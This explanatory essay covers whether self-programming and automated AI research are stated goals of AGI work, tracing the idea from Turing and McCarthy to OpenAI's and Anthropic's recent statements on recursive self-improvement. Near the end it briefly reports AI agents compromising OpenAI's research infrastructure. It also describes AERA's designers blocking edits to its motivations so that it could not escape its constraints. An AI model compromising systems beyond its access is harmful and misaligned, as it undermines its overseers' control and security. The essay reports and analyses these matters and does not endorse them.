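# Self-Programming and Automated AI Engineering: Whether They Are Goals of AGI Research, and Their Ethics

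## Key terms, and what counts as a stated goal

Self-programming is the ability of a computer system to produce or change the programs that govern its own behaviour. Automated AI engineering is the related use of AI systems to build AI, including writing code, running experiments, and training and testing models. Some people working toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth and ability of a human mind, want both. Several leading AI companies now state the aim in public, and the founders of AI listed self-improvement as a topic in their 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. But many researchers do not share or endorse this aim.

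The plainest statement of the goal is in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which gives March 2028 as the company's date for an "automated AI researcher", a system that would carry out whole research projects largely by itself. But when Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from companies, universities and nonprofits for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 of them put the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. A claim about what "AGI researchers want" is therefore nearly always wrong unless it specifies who stated the goal, in which document, and when.

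### What AGI means

AGI has no agreed definition. Many definitions come from the companies that sell the models, as *Pathways to AGI* (2026) points out, so a definition can easily end up favoring what a company's own product does well. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by Google DeepMind researchers, sets the threshold for AGI at roughly median human performance on a very broad set of cognitive tasks.

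Even the word "general" has several meanings. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction that he still updates, Wang (2007) distinguishes between a system that can solve every problem humans can solve, one that can solve every computable problem, and one that can at least try any problem it can represent. Large language models such as ChatGPT look like the obvious route to AGI only under the first meaning. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), much of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive is also disagreement about what would count as AGI.

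A workable middle course is to call a system AGI if it can do most intellectual work across many fields at about human level or above. AI research is intellectual work, so such a system could presumably do a good deal of it. This makes automated AI engineering hard to separate from AGI, since the definition more or less includes the ability to do it. But a researcher can want to build AGI without wanting it to build its successor.

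### Three things people call self-programming

Suppose someone has ten thousand files in one folder and wants a program to sort them.

A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and corrects code over many steps toward a goal. If a user asks one to sort her files, it might write a script that moves photographs to one folder and invoices to another, try it on a few files, fix a bug and deliver it. This is programming for another task, and it leaves the agent unchanged.

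Or the sorter might be able to edit its own rules. Its owner keeps moving scanned receipts from "Pictures" to "Tax", and after the twentieth time the sorter adds a rule to its own code that moves them for her. It has changed its own program while running, and now follows a rule that no programmer wrote.

The sorter could also leave its own code unchanged and write a second sorter from scratch. It runs both on a thousand test files and installs the new one if it makes fewer mistakes. The system has then engineered a successor. If the successor is also better at writing sorters, it can repeat the process.

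Before large language models, AGI researchers writing about self-programming mostly meant a running program that edits itself. In *Approaches and Assumptions of Self-Programming in Achieving Artificial General Intelligence*, Thórisson, Nivel and colleagues (2012) defined a self-programming system as one that takes a goal and a set of actions it can already perform, and composes those actions into a program that should reach the goal. The designers supply the principles in advance, and the system works out the details from experience at run time.

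They also distinguished levels of depth. At level one, the sorter builds new rules out of actions it already has, such as "read the date" and "move the file". At level two, it also makes new basic actions, such as a way to extract text from a scanned page. At level three, it changes the principles by which it makes rules and actions. Each added level makes a system more flexible but also less stable and harder to analyse. Thórisson and colleagues warned that without good principles to guide it, a system that programs itself has more ways to go wrong than an ordinary one.

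Their definition excludes much of what is now called self-improvement. Turning a specification into code does not qualify, because the result has to match the specification, much as a compiler's output has to match its input. Most machine learning does not qualify either, because it adjusts a program's parameters rather than composing a new program from actions. Under this definition, neither the coding agent's script nor the training of a better model is self-programming. The AI companies' announcements are mostly about engineering successors, so anyone who applies the 2012 definition to them will misjudge how old the aim is and how widely researchers hold it.

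The senses also differ in who can be held responsible when something goes wrong. If the coding agent's script deletes the invoices, its owner could have read the script before it ran. If the sorter's self-written rule deletes them, neither the owner nor the original programmer wrote the instruction. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases like this, in which a machine causes harm and no person seems fairly answerable for it.

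### What "its own code" means in a modern model

A modern AI model, unlike the sorter, is a very large set of numbers, usually called weights. Training adjusts the weights in small steps over many examples until the outputs are good. Nobody writes them by hand or can read them as a programmer reads code. Ordinary code surrounds the model. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) calls this code the harness, which consists of the standing instructions, the tools, the memory, and the rules for when to stop. A model on its own returns an answer and stops, so it needs a harness to become an agent.

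When someone says an AI "improves its own code", it matters which part changes. An agent can edit its harness quickly, and people can read the edits. But Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, thinks an agent that keeps redesigning its harness will probably run out of gains soon if the model inside it stays fixed.

An AI system can also improve the training process by finding a better algorithm or producing better data. Better data alone can improve a system greatly. Genewein and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that reached superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go by training on the results of its own play, while its design stayed the same. Finally, some methods change the numbers directly while the model is in use, without a separate training phase. "Code" is a poor word for what these methods change, although they may alter the system's behaviour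 more than any edit to the harness would.

All of these routes need a standard for what counts as better. In their survey of 1,250 papers, Chen and colleagues mainly distinguish methods by whether the system can change this standard. Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed, outside standard, as when the new sorter has to beat the old one on the same thousand files. Open-ended self-improvement lets the system change the standard as well. Nearly all the papers they surveyed describe bounded self-refinement, and in most of them a person still audits the results.

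### Why self-improvement need not explode

Recursive self-improvement, or RSI, is a process in which an AI system builds a more capable version of itself or a successor, which then does the same. Writers disagree about how much of the work the AI must do. *When AI builds itself*, an essay from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. Ord uses it for anything from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it. On his weblog, the programmer Willison (2026) describes it as AI systems that "help train their successors", which is roughly how people use the term in conversation.

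The loop can run through a whole laboratory of people, AI agents, automated tests and computers, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) emphasises. The word "self" still applies, even if no single machine modifies itself, provided that the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for the next.

These differences matter for red lines, which are limits that should trigger a strong response by developers or governments once crossed. If governments drew one at "recursive self-improvement", the world would already have crossed it under Ord's definition, whereas Anthropic wrote of its own stricter definition, "We are not there yet".

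An intelligence explosion is a hypothesized result of RSI. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a more modest version, in which years of AI progress happen in months or less.

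Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. Suppose each sorter builds a successor, and the first successor is 10% better than the original, the second is 5% better than the first, and so on, with the gain halving each time. The process is recursive and never stops, but no sorter ever becomes more than about a fifth better than the original.

Ord works through the general case. Let A stand for an AI system's capability, and suppose that its rate of improvement depends on its present level according to dA/dt = kAʳ. If r equals 1, doubling the capability doubles the speed of improvement, and growth is exponential. If r is less than 1, growth is slower than exponential, even though the system is improving itself the whole time. If r is greater than 1, the curve climbs toward a vertical line at a finite date, which is the mathematician's "singularity". (Other equations give growth that beats every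 exponential and still never goes vertical.)

In models borrowed from the economics of growth, r equals 1 + λ − β if AI does all the research and the supply of computing power stays fixed. λ measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at once. It is 1 if doubling the number of researchers doubles the progress, and lower if they duplicate one another's work. β measures how much harder new ideas are to find once the easy ones are used up. An explosion then requires λ to exceed β. Ord warns that if the two are close, measurements as rough as today's could hardly show whether an explosion will happen.

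He also includes the time each pass through the loop takes, which the simpler models leave out. The growth curve cannot become vertical unless this time shrinks toward zero. An agent can redesign its harness in seconds, but developing better training methods takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology would take decades.

Bottlenecks are the other reason for doubt. If writing code takes up half of a research project and an AI makes it instantaneous, the project goes only twice as fast, because everything else takes as long as before. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where some experts expected such limits to keep progress manageable, while others expected AI to clear each bottleneck in turn. The organisers concluded that new data might not settle the matter, since each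 camp can explain away the other's evidence.

But the absence of an explosion would not make RSI safe. Ord notes that a steady tenfold speed-up would still produce a decade's worth of progress every year, even if the shape of the curve did not change.

### Four grades of evidence for a goal

A stated goal is an aim that a researcher or organisation has declared in a citable document or public statement. People often treat much weaker evidence as equivalent, so it helps to grade the evidence.

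The best evidence that a technology is a research goal is someone writing that they are trying to build it. OpenAI's "We aim to safely build an automated AI researcher" is a very direct example.

A stated means to another end is a little weaker as a commitment, because it lasts only as long as the means looks useful. For example, one reason OpenAI gives in the same document for wanting automated research is that it could help solve alignment, the problem of making an AI system's aims and conduct match what people intend and value. Someone who wants automated research for that reason should lose interest if it turns out to make alignment harder.

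An expected by-product is an even weaker form of stated goal. Anthropic describes full recursive self-improvement as where a trend points and as "not inevitable", which on its face is a forecast. But the essay's subtitle is "Our progress toward recursive self-improvement", and the trend consists partly of Anthropic's own decisions to delegate more of its AI development to Claude, so the company is partly forecasting the result of its own policy.

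The last grade is an aim that outsiders infer from spending and hiring. By mid-August 2026 the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 a day of coding-agent output at list prices, or about $150,000 over a working year. Toner and colleagues suggest other signs of how far automation has gone and what managers expect of it, such as how much computing power goes to experiments that AI systems designed, or whether a company lays off junior research engineers while it hires research scientists. Spending is harder to fake than a mission statement, but these signs are ambiguous evidence of an aim, because a company that only wanted to ship better chatbots sooner would also spend heavily on coding agents.

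Stated aims can be more or less ambitious than actual ones. A frontier AI company, meaning one that trains the most capable general-purpose models, has reasons to overstate its aims. It needs investors and recruits, and the promise of a machine that builds better machines excites people. One startup founder told Field and colleagues that the labs have to raise another $20 billion every year while managing investors' expectations. Stated goals can also be easier to reach than they sound. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", based on its own measurements and its own definition of an intern.

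Companies have equally good reasons to understate their aims. Competitive advantage came up in 12 of the 25 interviews as a reason for companies to keep models that can do AI research to themselves. The interviewees were talking about models rather than aims, but a company that hides a model from its rivals has much the same reason to be vague about what the model is for. Public alarm and the prospect of regulation are further reasons to be vague. Outsiders know only what these companies choose to publish about their work, and Chen and colleagues point out that the most advanced work is the most hidden.

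Sometimes the wording can be read in two ways. OpenAI wrote that its reasons for automating research "do not mean that rapid RSI is necessarily an outcome we should pursue", but ended the same document by calling progress toward "aligned RSI" important for its mission. Two days later, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, like many AI companies, has been pursuing recursive self-improvement. Both the report and the disclaimer are fair, because OpenAI expressed reservations about the speed and safety of RSI but did not disown the aim.

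## Self-improvement as an aim in founding papers and AGI research programmes

### Learning machines in the 1950s

The founders of AI wanted machines that could improve themselves, but mostly as a means to other goals. The British mathematician Alan Turing wanted to save programming labour. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed judging a machine by whether it could pass for a human in typed conversation, and he thought a billion binary digits of storage would probably be enough for this. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at his speed would need about fifty years to write a billion, even "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket".

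Turing suggested writing a program for a child's mind instead, and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain resembled a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets. A teacher would reward and punish the child machine, and give it orders in a symbolic language, because rewards alone carry too little information. The machine would take some rules from the teacher, but he expected it to work out others for itself. One of his examples is a rule against using a slow method when a faster one exists. This rule concerns how to reason, so a machine that learned it from experience would have reprogrammed part of its own thinking.

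Turing asked how a machine's rules of operation can change if they describe everything it will ever do. He answered that the rules that change in learning are lesser ones, "claiming only an ephemeral validity", and suggested a comparison with the Constitution of the United States, under which ordinary laws can change.

The child machine would not design its own successor, though. Turing expected an experimenter to try one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. He likened this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in the place of natural selection. He went further only when he answered the objection that a machine cannot think about itself. A machine could help to write its own programs, he replied, and could "modify its own programmes so as to achieve some purpose more effectively". He called these "possibilities of the near future". This is a forecast, and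 weak evidence that he was trying to build such a machine. The child machine is better evidence, because Turing recommended it as a means to his end and had experimented with one. (He taught it a few things, but thought his teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.)

*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) proposed a two-month study in which ten men would try to find out how to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only humans could then solve, "and improve themselves". This is the best grade of evidence that self-improvement was a research aim, since four named people stated in writing what they would attempt.

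The 1955 Dartmouth proposal lists "Self-Improvement" fifth among its seven topics but gives it only three sentences. The proposal says that a truly intelligent machine would "probably" improve itself, that some existing schemes deserve more study, and that researchers could also study the question abstractly. The passage presents self-improvement as an expected by-product of intelligence and does not specify what a machine would improve. None of the four men who wrote the proposal listed self-improvement in the short biographies attached to it, although Claude Shannon listed the design of machines that learn, Marvin Minsky a machine that simulated learning by nerve nets, and Nathaniel Rochester his techniques for automatic programming.

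Minsky later made a bolder prediction, quoted in Yampolskiy (2015), that "a rapid evolutionary process" would begin once people had devised programs with "a genuine capacity for self-improvement". Like Good's 1965 paper, this describes what would follow if somebody built such programs, and it does not commit Minsky to trying to build them.

### McCarthy's improvable improver

John McCarthy, another of the Dartmouth four, gave the most exact early statement of the aim. In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy (1959) described an "advice taker", a program that people could improve just by telling it things in a formal language, without knowing how it worked inside. His ultimate objective was to make programs that "learn from their experience as effectively as humans do".

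McCarthy thought the field was very far from this. Arthur Samuel's checkers program could already adjust the weight it gave to different features of a position, but Samuel had planned for that kind of change. No program at the time could discover an abstract principle of play for itself. The only known way to make a machine able to learn any behaviour was to have it generate behaviours and try them out, as Friedberg had done with computer programs. McCarthy objected that interesting behaviours are very rare among the possible ones, and that a small, sensible change in behaviour seldom corresponds to a small change in the code. He compared the method to altering a blueprint at random, which usually produces a wart or a part that does not fit.

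He then listed five features that a system would need if it was to "evolve intelligence of human order":

1. The system can represent every possible behaviour, so it must be able to write programs in a general-purpose language or construct arbitrary automata.
2. It can express interesting changes in its behaviour in a simple way.
3. It can improve all but the most routine aspects of its behaviour, and "the improving mechanism should be improvable" as well.
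4. It has, or develops, a concept of partial success, because on hard problems outright success comes too seldom to learn from.
5. It can make subroutines, which are reusable pieces of program, and can pick out the promising ones even though a subroutine is usually neither good nor bad in itself.

The third feature describes recursive self-improvement in one sentence, six years before Good did. A sorter that only gets better at filing would not have this feature, because it must also be able to improve its method of improving.

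The sentence, though, presents self-improvement as a means rather than a goal. McCarthy wanted human-level learning and believed that it required an improvement mechanism that could itself be improved. He was not working on that mechanism, and he left learning from experience until the advice taker could take advice. He wrote that his work concentrated mainly on the second feature, because a program must be able to be told something before it can learn it.

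His critics also focused on other problems. In the discussion printed with McCarthy's paper, the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel said that it belonged in the "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas", which Good had recently proposed. McCarthy's worked example was a machine at a desk that has to get to the airport and deduces that it should walk to its car. Bar-Hillel replied that this conclusion didn't follow, since a taxi might be cheaper or the traveller might cancel the flight. He added that McCarthy's premises left out time altogether, and asked how the machine would pick out the few facts that mattered even if it somehow had millions in memory. He called the gap between McCarthy's general programme and its execution "enormous".

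McCarthy answered that he had meant the example as an aid to thinking about kinds of reasoning, not as a practical problem. He granted that real problems were more complex, but he thought the small case already contained the conceptual difficulties, so anyone who solved them there could easily add the complexity.

Bar-Hillel's objections were about feasibility, and he said he had "little quarrel" with the general programme once he discounted its philosophy. No speaker in the printed discussion brought up the idea of an improving mechanism that improves itself, perhaps because it seemed unobjectionable or too remote to argue about.

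### Why the aim receded

By the 2000s, sceptics used the term "bootstrap fallacy" for the hope that a machine could keep improving itself without limit. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) traced the phrase to decades of learning systems that stalled at a disappointingly low level, with EURISKO among the best known. In Hall's account, some programs learned from experience but only within an area fixed in advance, while the general ones "learned" only when somebody programmed them. McCarthy's advice taker inspired a good deal of work on planning and knowledge representation, but it never showed the general learning he had wanted it for.

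Automatic programming, the attempt to have computers write code, also declined. It was a strong subfield for AI's first quarter-century but had largely disappeared by the time Hall wrote. Lou Steinberg suggested to him that a machine needs arbitrary knowledge of the real world to write a program from a description much simpler than the program itself. For example, someone who asks for a program to file her invoices does not explain what an invoice is.

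Meanwhile, narrow programs such as chess programs and speech recognisers worked, had clear measures of success and often had paying users, so many researchers turned to them. The scarcity of statements about self-improvement in these decades is therefore poor evidence that researchers had rejected the aim. Many may have stopped writing about it because they did not know how to achieve it.

Hall did not accept that bootstrapping is a fallacy. A single scientist has a limited memory and lifespan, but the scientific community seems to have no limit on what it can learn, and a machine could in principle emulate that community. He inferred that runaway improvement would need many AI systems as capable as research scientists, so it would come later and more slowly than enthusiasts imagined. He also predicted that the first human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers",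 which looks wrong given today's coding agents.

### Seed AI and the autonomous rover

The revival began outside the academic mainstream. In a mailing-list post of November 1999, Yudkowsky, a young AI theorist, defined a "seed AI" as one that understands its own source code and can rewrite that code and its architecture. It would redesign itself to be more intelligent, then use that added intelligence to redesign itself again. He expected this to continue until the AI reached the limits of the available hardware or became intelligent enough to invent nanotechnology.

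The post defines a term but states no aim. The aim came the next year in *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), which set out the technologies and efforts needed to create a smarter-than-human intelligence and named a seed AI as the method. Self-improvement is strictly a means to another end here too, but Yudkowsky's plan depended on it, whereas McCarthy could build an advice taker without first making its improving mechanism improvable.

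Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), published through the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), dealt with the design of a benevolent AI. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper, credits his writings of 2001 and 2007 with the now familiar definition of recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves its capacity to improve and not just its performance on a task. McCarthy's third requirement described much the same idea, but he did not name it.

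*Seed AI*, an entry in the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum that Yudkowsky founded, lists the Singularity Institute and two AGI projects, OpenCog and Adaptive AI, as pursuing the goal. A wiki entry is weaker evidence than a statement from the projects themselves, and OpenCog's own leader had mixed feelings about the goal.

Eric Nivel and Kristinn Thórisson, two researchers in Reykjavik, came to self-programming through engineering. In *Self-Programming* (2009), they complained that most "autonomous" machines work only in conditions their designers described beforehand. If an alien appeared in front of a Mars rover, people on Earth might notice, but the rover would carry on with its mission until engineers uploaded new software. Nivel and Thórisson wanted a rover that could give itself a new mission and the skills to carry it out, so they defined autonomy as a process of self-programming.

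A self-programming machine in their sense contains three categories of code. Some programs act on the world or on the machine's other programs. Models describe what those programs do, what resources they use and how the world behaves. The third category records the past, present and expected states of the machine and its surroundings. The machine plans by generating new programs and learns by modifying existing ones to work better. The designers write a "bootstrap segment" by hand to give it code to start from.

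The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, would rewrite its own code only after proving mathematically that the change was an improvement. Nivel and Thórisson rejected this approach because a proof needs a complete formal description of the hardware and operating system, and real computers are too complicated, and change too fast, for anyone to write one. Their machine would instead test changes by experiment, which is feasible on real computers but does not guarantee improvement. A program also cannot easily work out the purpose of code that humans wrote for one another in ordinary programming languages. Nivel and Thórisson therefore gave their prototype, Ikon Flux, its own language, in which programs consist of short fragments that other programs can read, produce and modify.

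Their stated aim was a machine that adapts to unforeseen situations, and they planned to achieve it through self-programming. Because they defined autonomy as self-programming, anyone who wants autonomy in their sense also wants self-programming. This doesn't apply to people who use the word differently, such as an engineer who asks for a more autonomous rover and may only want it to avoid rocks.

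### Is self-programming more than learning?

The Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines (IIIM) organised a half-day workshop on self-programming on 4 August 2011, during an AGI conference held at Google's headquarters in California. The schedule, IIIM's *Artificial General Intelligence 2011 (AGI-11) Workshop* (2011), lists seven papers and a ninety-minute panel. According to IIIM's *Summary of Workshop on Self-Programming, 2011* (2011), two of the general issues were whether self-programming differs from ordinary learning, and whether it can help to produce AGI or is useful only to a system that already has human-level intelligence.

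Ben Goertzel, who led OpenCog, had meant to write about advanced self-programming in his own system but found that he could not say where learning ended and self-programming began. *Self-Programming = Learning about Intelligence-Critical System Features* (Goertzel, 2011) describes two systems that run the same ten mental processes. In one system the processes are built into the foundations, and in the other they are contents loaded onto a simpler foundation. If both systems improve the same process in the same way, the first counts as having reprogrammed itself and the second as having only learned.

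He concluded that the difference is one of degree. For a feature x of a system and a period of time T, he proposed:

self-programming(x; T) = amount of learning about(x; T) × intelligence-criticality(x; T)

A feature is intelligence-critical to the extent that changes in it help to predict changes in the system's intelligence. Suppose the sorter learns the same amount, 0.5 on some scale, about its rule for receipts and its procedure for noticing corrections. If the rule has a criticality of 0.1 and the procedure 0.9, the changes score 0.05 and 0.45, so both count as self-programming, but the second counts nine times as much. Goertzel restricted the formula to changes that raise intelligence, because a system can also reprogram itself to be less intelligent.

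In the journal issue that grew out of the workshop, the working definition by Thórisson and colleagues excluded learning that only adjusts parameters. Under Goertzel's formula, however, training a large language model is a strong case of self-programming if the training procedure counts as part of the system, because the model's weights are about as intelligence-critical as anything in it.

Pei Wang, who also edited the journal issue, took a third position in *Behavioral Self-Programming by Reasoning* (2011), defining self-programming by what a system does. An ordinary program gives the same response whenever it meets the same problem, whereas a self-programming system has no predetermined algorithm for the problem and responds according to its experience so far. He thought a system could achieve this by modifying its source code, but that doing so was often "not the most reliable, feasible,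 and efficient approach".

His own system, NARS, derives new behaviour by reasoning. If it observes that one event follows another, it forms a tentative belief that the first leads to the second. A single inference of this kind gives the belief a confidence of at most 0.5, and further evidence raises the confidence, but never to certainty. If the second event is a goal, the first becomes a candidate goal, unless NARS also has a belief that the first leads to something very undesirable. Chains of such beliefs act as programs. The rules of inference stay fixed, so reasoning, learning and self-programming are one process, and the system doesn't need to change its own code.

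For Nivel and Thórisson, by contrast, learning is part of self-programming, since their machine learns by modifying its programs. The choice of definition affects how many researchers count as sharing the aim. Nearly every AI researcher has wanted self-programming if it just means learning from experience, but far fewer have if it means rewriting source code, and even Wang is then a doubtful case.

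The papers divide less neatly on whether self-programming comes before or after AGI. Thórisson and colleagues argued that a general system must generate much of itself because programmers cannot foresee everything it will need. They expected a successful system to generate several hundred times more code than its designers had supplied. Wang's system programs its own behaviour from the start, without needing human-level intelligence first. Hall, who also spoke at the workshop, had argued in 2007 that unlimited improvement would require machines as capable as research scientists. These positions are compatible, because a system could need modest self-programming to become general and general intelligence to redesign itself well.

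OpenCog's developers planned to let the system import its own source code, reason about it and recompile itself, which is close to Yudkowsky's definition of a seed AI. But in the paper describing this plan, Goertzel wrote that he remained "ambivalent" about whether self-programming was an important notion for AGI. He added that a system should be especially careful when changing the parts critical to its intelligence, and should perhaps back itself up first.

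The editors of the journal issue also softened their language. In the call for papers, IIIM described some form of self-programming as "a necessary component" of AGI. When the issue appeared, the same four editors wrote that the abilities involved are matters of degree, and that calling them necessary may be inappropriate. They still thought hand-written systems were unlikely to reach human-level intelligence.

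### AERA, a system that rewrites its own models

*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013), from the Reykjavik programme, names "bounded recursive self-improvement and generality" among the key objectives of its approach. This states the aim more explicitly than anything McCarthy wrote. The paper reports on a working prototype, S1, built on an architecture called AERA. Schmidhuber was one of the paper's thirteen co-authors, although it explains at length why AERA does without the proofs that his Gödel machine requires.

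AERA starts from a seed, a small amount of code written by its designers. The seed contains a few basic commands, some categories of sensory data, a few goals and some initial models. A model is a tiny program that links a cause to an effect, such as "if the hand grabs the cube, the cube is attached to the hand". AERA can run a model forwards to predict the effect when it observes the cause, or backwards to adopt the cause as a subgoal when the effect is a goal.

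AERA starts rewriting itself when a prediction fails or a goal comes true unexpectedly. It writes new models of what might have caused the event and tries them out. Each new model begins with low reliability, so it has little influence until supporting evidence builds up. AERA discards models whose predictions keep failing. Because the system changes by adding and removing very small parts, one bad rewrite should not break it, and nobody has to prove that a change is optimal. Nivel and colleagues expected only the best available models to survive, though these may not be the best possible.

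AERA cannot rewrite the software that executes its models. Its designers also kept it from changing how its motivations are managed, because a system that could edit its motivations might escape the constraints they had set. The word "bounded" in the title mainly refers to these limits, which resemble Turing's answer to his own puzzle, in which lesser rules change under fixed ones.

Nivel and colleagues tested S1 on conversation. One person interviewed another in a simulated videoconference, where both appeared as animated figures at a desk, and S1 received their speech and movements as data. S1 then took the place of one of them.

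In the first experiment, the interviewer told the interviewee to pick up cubes and spheres and put them elsewhere. S1 watched for about two and a half minutes, or about 17 turns of conversation, and then played either role without error. It had learned that to move an object it must first grab it and then move its hand, that "there" goes with a pointing gesture, and that as interviewer it could get an object moved by asking the interviewee to do it.

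The second experiment was harder. The participants discussed how to recycle things like glass bottles and aluminium cans, with a vocabulary of 100 words, and S1 received no grammar. It needed about 20 hours of observation, roughly 8,000 turns, and again made no errors afterwards. It also coped with a situation it had never seen. When the human interviewee deliberately gave long answers to the first questions, S1, as interviewer, predicted that the interview would overrun and interrupted him.

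For 2013 this was an impressive amount of learning from such a small seed, but it is weak evidence of recursive self-improvement. Both experiments measured how well S1 conducted an interview, not whether it had become better at learning. The conditions were also favourable, since the humans in the first experiment were two of the system's developers, and a filter in the second removed every word outside the permitted hundred. Nivel and colleagues acknowledged that S1 learned only from surprises, had difficulty with hidden causes and lacked the curiosity to run its own experiments. They also wrote that claiming bounded self-improvement in general would require showing that the method scales, and that it was too early to say whether it does.

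Thórisson still held this aim after the prototype. In *Seed-Programmed Autonomous General Learning* (2020), he hoped for a machine that could apply learning to any phenomenon, starting from a seed that refers to a few things the machine can observe.

### Respectable, but how common?

For more than half a century, researchers could openly declare self-improvement as an aim. The Dartmouth proposal, written by four researchers from Harvard, IBM, Bell Telephone Laboratories and Dartmouth, included it in the opening paragraph. The European Union partly funded AERA, but through a project on humanoids that learn social skills by observation, so the funding is better evidence of an interest in sociable robots than in self-rewriting ones.

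Documents like these cannot show what proportion of researchers shared the aim, because an AI researcher with no interest in self-improving machines had no reason to write a paper about the subject. The same few people also appear repeatedly. Thórisson and Wang helped to organise the 2011 workshop and to edit the journal issue. Three of the issue's four articles were by people who had spoken at the workshop, and the fourth was mainly about how a system could learn language. The editors thought that the research community had "only barely begun" to address self-programming. Even among these people, who were the most likely to care about the subject, Goertzel had doubts.

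## What AI companies say they are trying to build

In 2011, researchers who wanted machines to program themselves held a half-day workshop on the subject. By 2026, several of the largest AI companies had stated some version of this goal in writing, and OpenAI had set dates for it. The companies vary widely in how firmly they commit to the goal, and Microsoft describes its own goal in terms that seem to exclude part of it.

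Some AI companies use the term recursive self-improvement (RSI) in its broad sense and others in its strict one, according to the Associated Press' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). Even people at the same company can seem to disagree. The Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, quoted in Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*, called RSI "in the broadest sense" a "present phenomenon". But Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had written in October 2025 that "we are not yet at 'self-improving AI'", only at AI that improves "bits of the next AI" (reprinted in Scientific American). Both can be right, since Hubinger was using a broad sense and Clark a strict one. Saying that self-improvement has or hasn't begun is therefore weak evidence of whether the speaker wants it.

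### OpenAI's automated researcher

OpenAI's aim has become more specific over eight years. In its 2018 charter, the company committed itself to AGI, which it defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". AI research is economically valuable work, so a system that met this definition could presumably do a lot of it, though OpenAI did not state this in the charter.

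In July 2023 OpenAI announced a more direct goal, to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human level. The company doubted that people could supervise systems much smarter than themselves, so it wanted AI to do much of the research on how to align them. The team broke up within a year, but interest in building an artificial researcher continued.

By October 2025, according to TechCrunch's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*, OpenAI was aiming for an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by 2028. It described the full researcher as a "system capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects". Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the company might fail completely. OpenAI had also stopped presenting the planned researcher primarily as a means to alignment, as it had in 2023, and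 in 2026 it said that an automated AI researcher "can also be" an alignment researcher.

OpenAI has since changed the wording of its 2028 target, so anyone judging whether the company hit it will have to choose a version. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), a plan published in June, lists an automated AI researcher first among the company's three main goals. However, it attaches the date of March 2028 to an "internal belief" that OpenAI "may have a significant fraction of our research being done by AI systems" alongside its own staff. This forecast is fairly modest, because OpenAI could fulfil it with many good coding agents, even if no system could complete a big project alone. In September the company again wrote about "creating an automated AI researcher by March of 2028", this time one that works under human supervision.

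In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own assessment, it had met its earlier target of building a research intern. It defined an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to OpenAI's own records, over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. This is compatible with the definition, because interns get help too, but the intern is still far from a system that delivers projects autonomously.

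The most direct statement of the aim came on the same day, when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *An Alien Mind* that "we focus OpenAI research towards RSI" (Pachocki, 2026). This is the strongest kind of declared aim, since it comes from the person who leads the research. Pachocki also wrote that OpenAI believes it could make its models better at mathematics with more attention, but does not prioritize this "because of the urgency we feel about RSI and automated alignment research". That choice is better evidence of what OpenAI wants than a list of its goals would be.

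Pachocki described the automated researcher as part of the first of three "north stars". The other two were the benefits of scientific progress and economic growth, and a personal AGI for everyone. These match the three goals in the June plan, but by September the company had become more open about the kind of process it had in mind. Pachocki now wrote about finding ways for people "to remain part of the self-improvement loop", whereas in June he and Altman had written only about automating "the research process itself".

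He also said he does not think the research community should collectively accelerate deep learning research by a large amount, especially in the short term, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. In its official report that day, which contains the reservation about rapid RSI, OpenAI admitted that it had not yet worked out a safe way to reach full RSI with aligned systems. These positions are consistent but uncomfortable to hold together, because the company is directing its research at something it is unsure anyone should reach quickly.

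The reservation has had some practical effect. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In August it put further security restrictions on its newest model, Astra. In the training work OpenAI analysed, the computing power going to Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, but other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. The restrictions apparently slowed OpenAI's overall work much less than its work on Astra.

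### Is Anthropic stating a goal or making a forecast?

Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, by Clark and Marina Favaro, contains no statement as direct as Pachocki's. The essay describes the company's history as a series of stages. People first wrote all the code by hand, then copied snippets from chatbots, then used coding agents, and now have agents that delegate hours of work to other agents. In the next stage, titled "Closing the loop" and dated "20XX?", Claude could continuously improve future versions of Claude.

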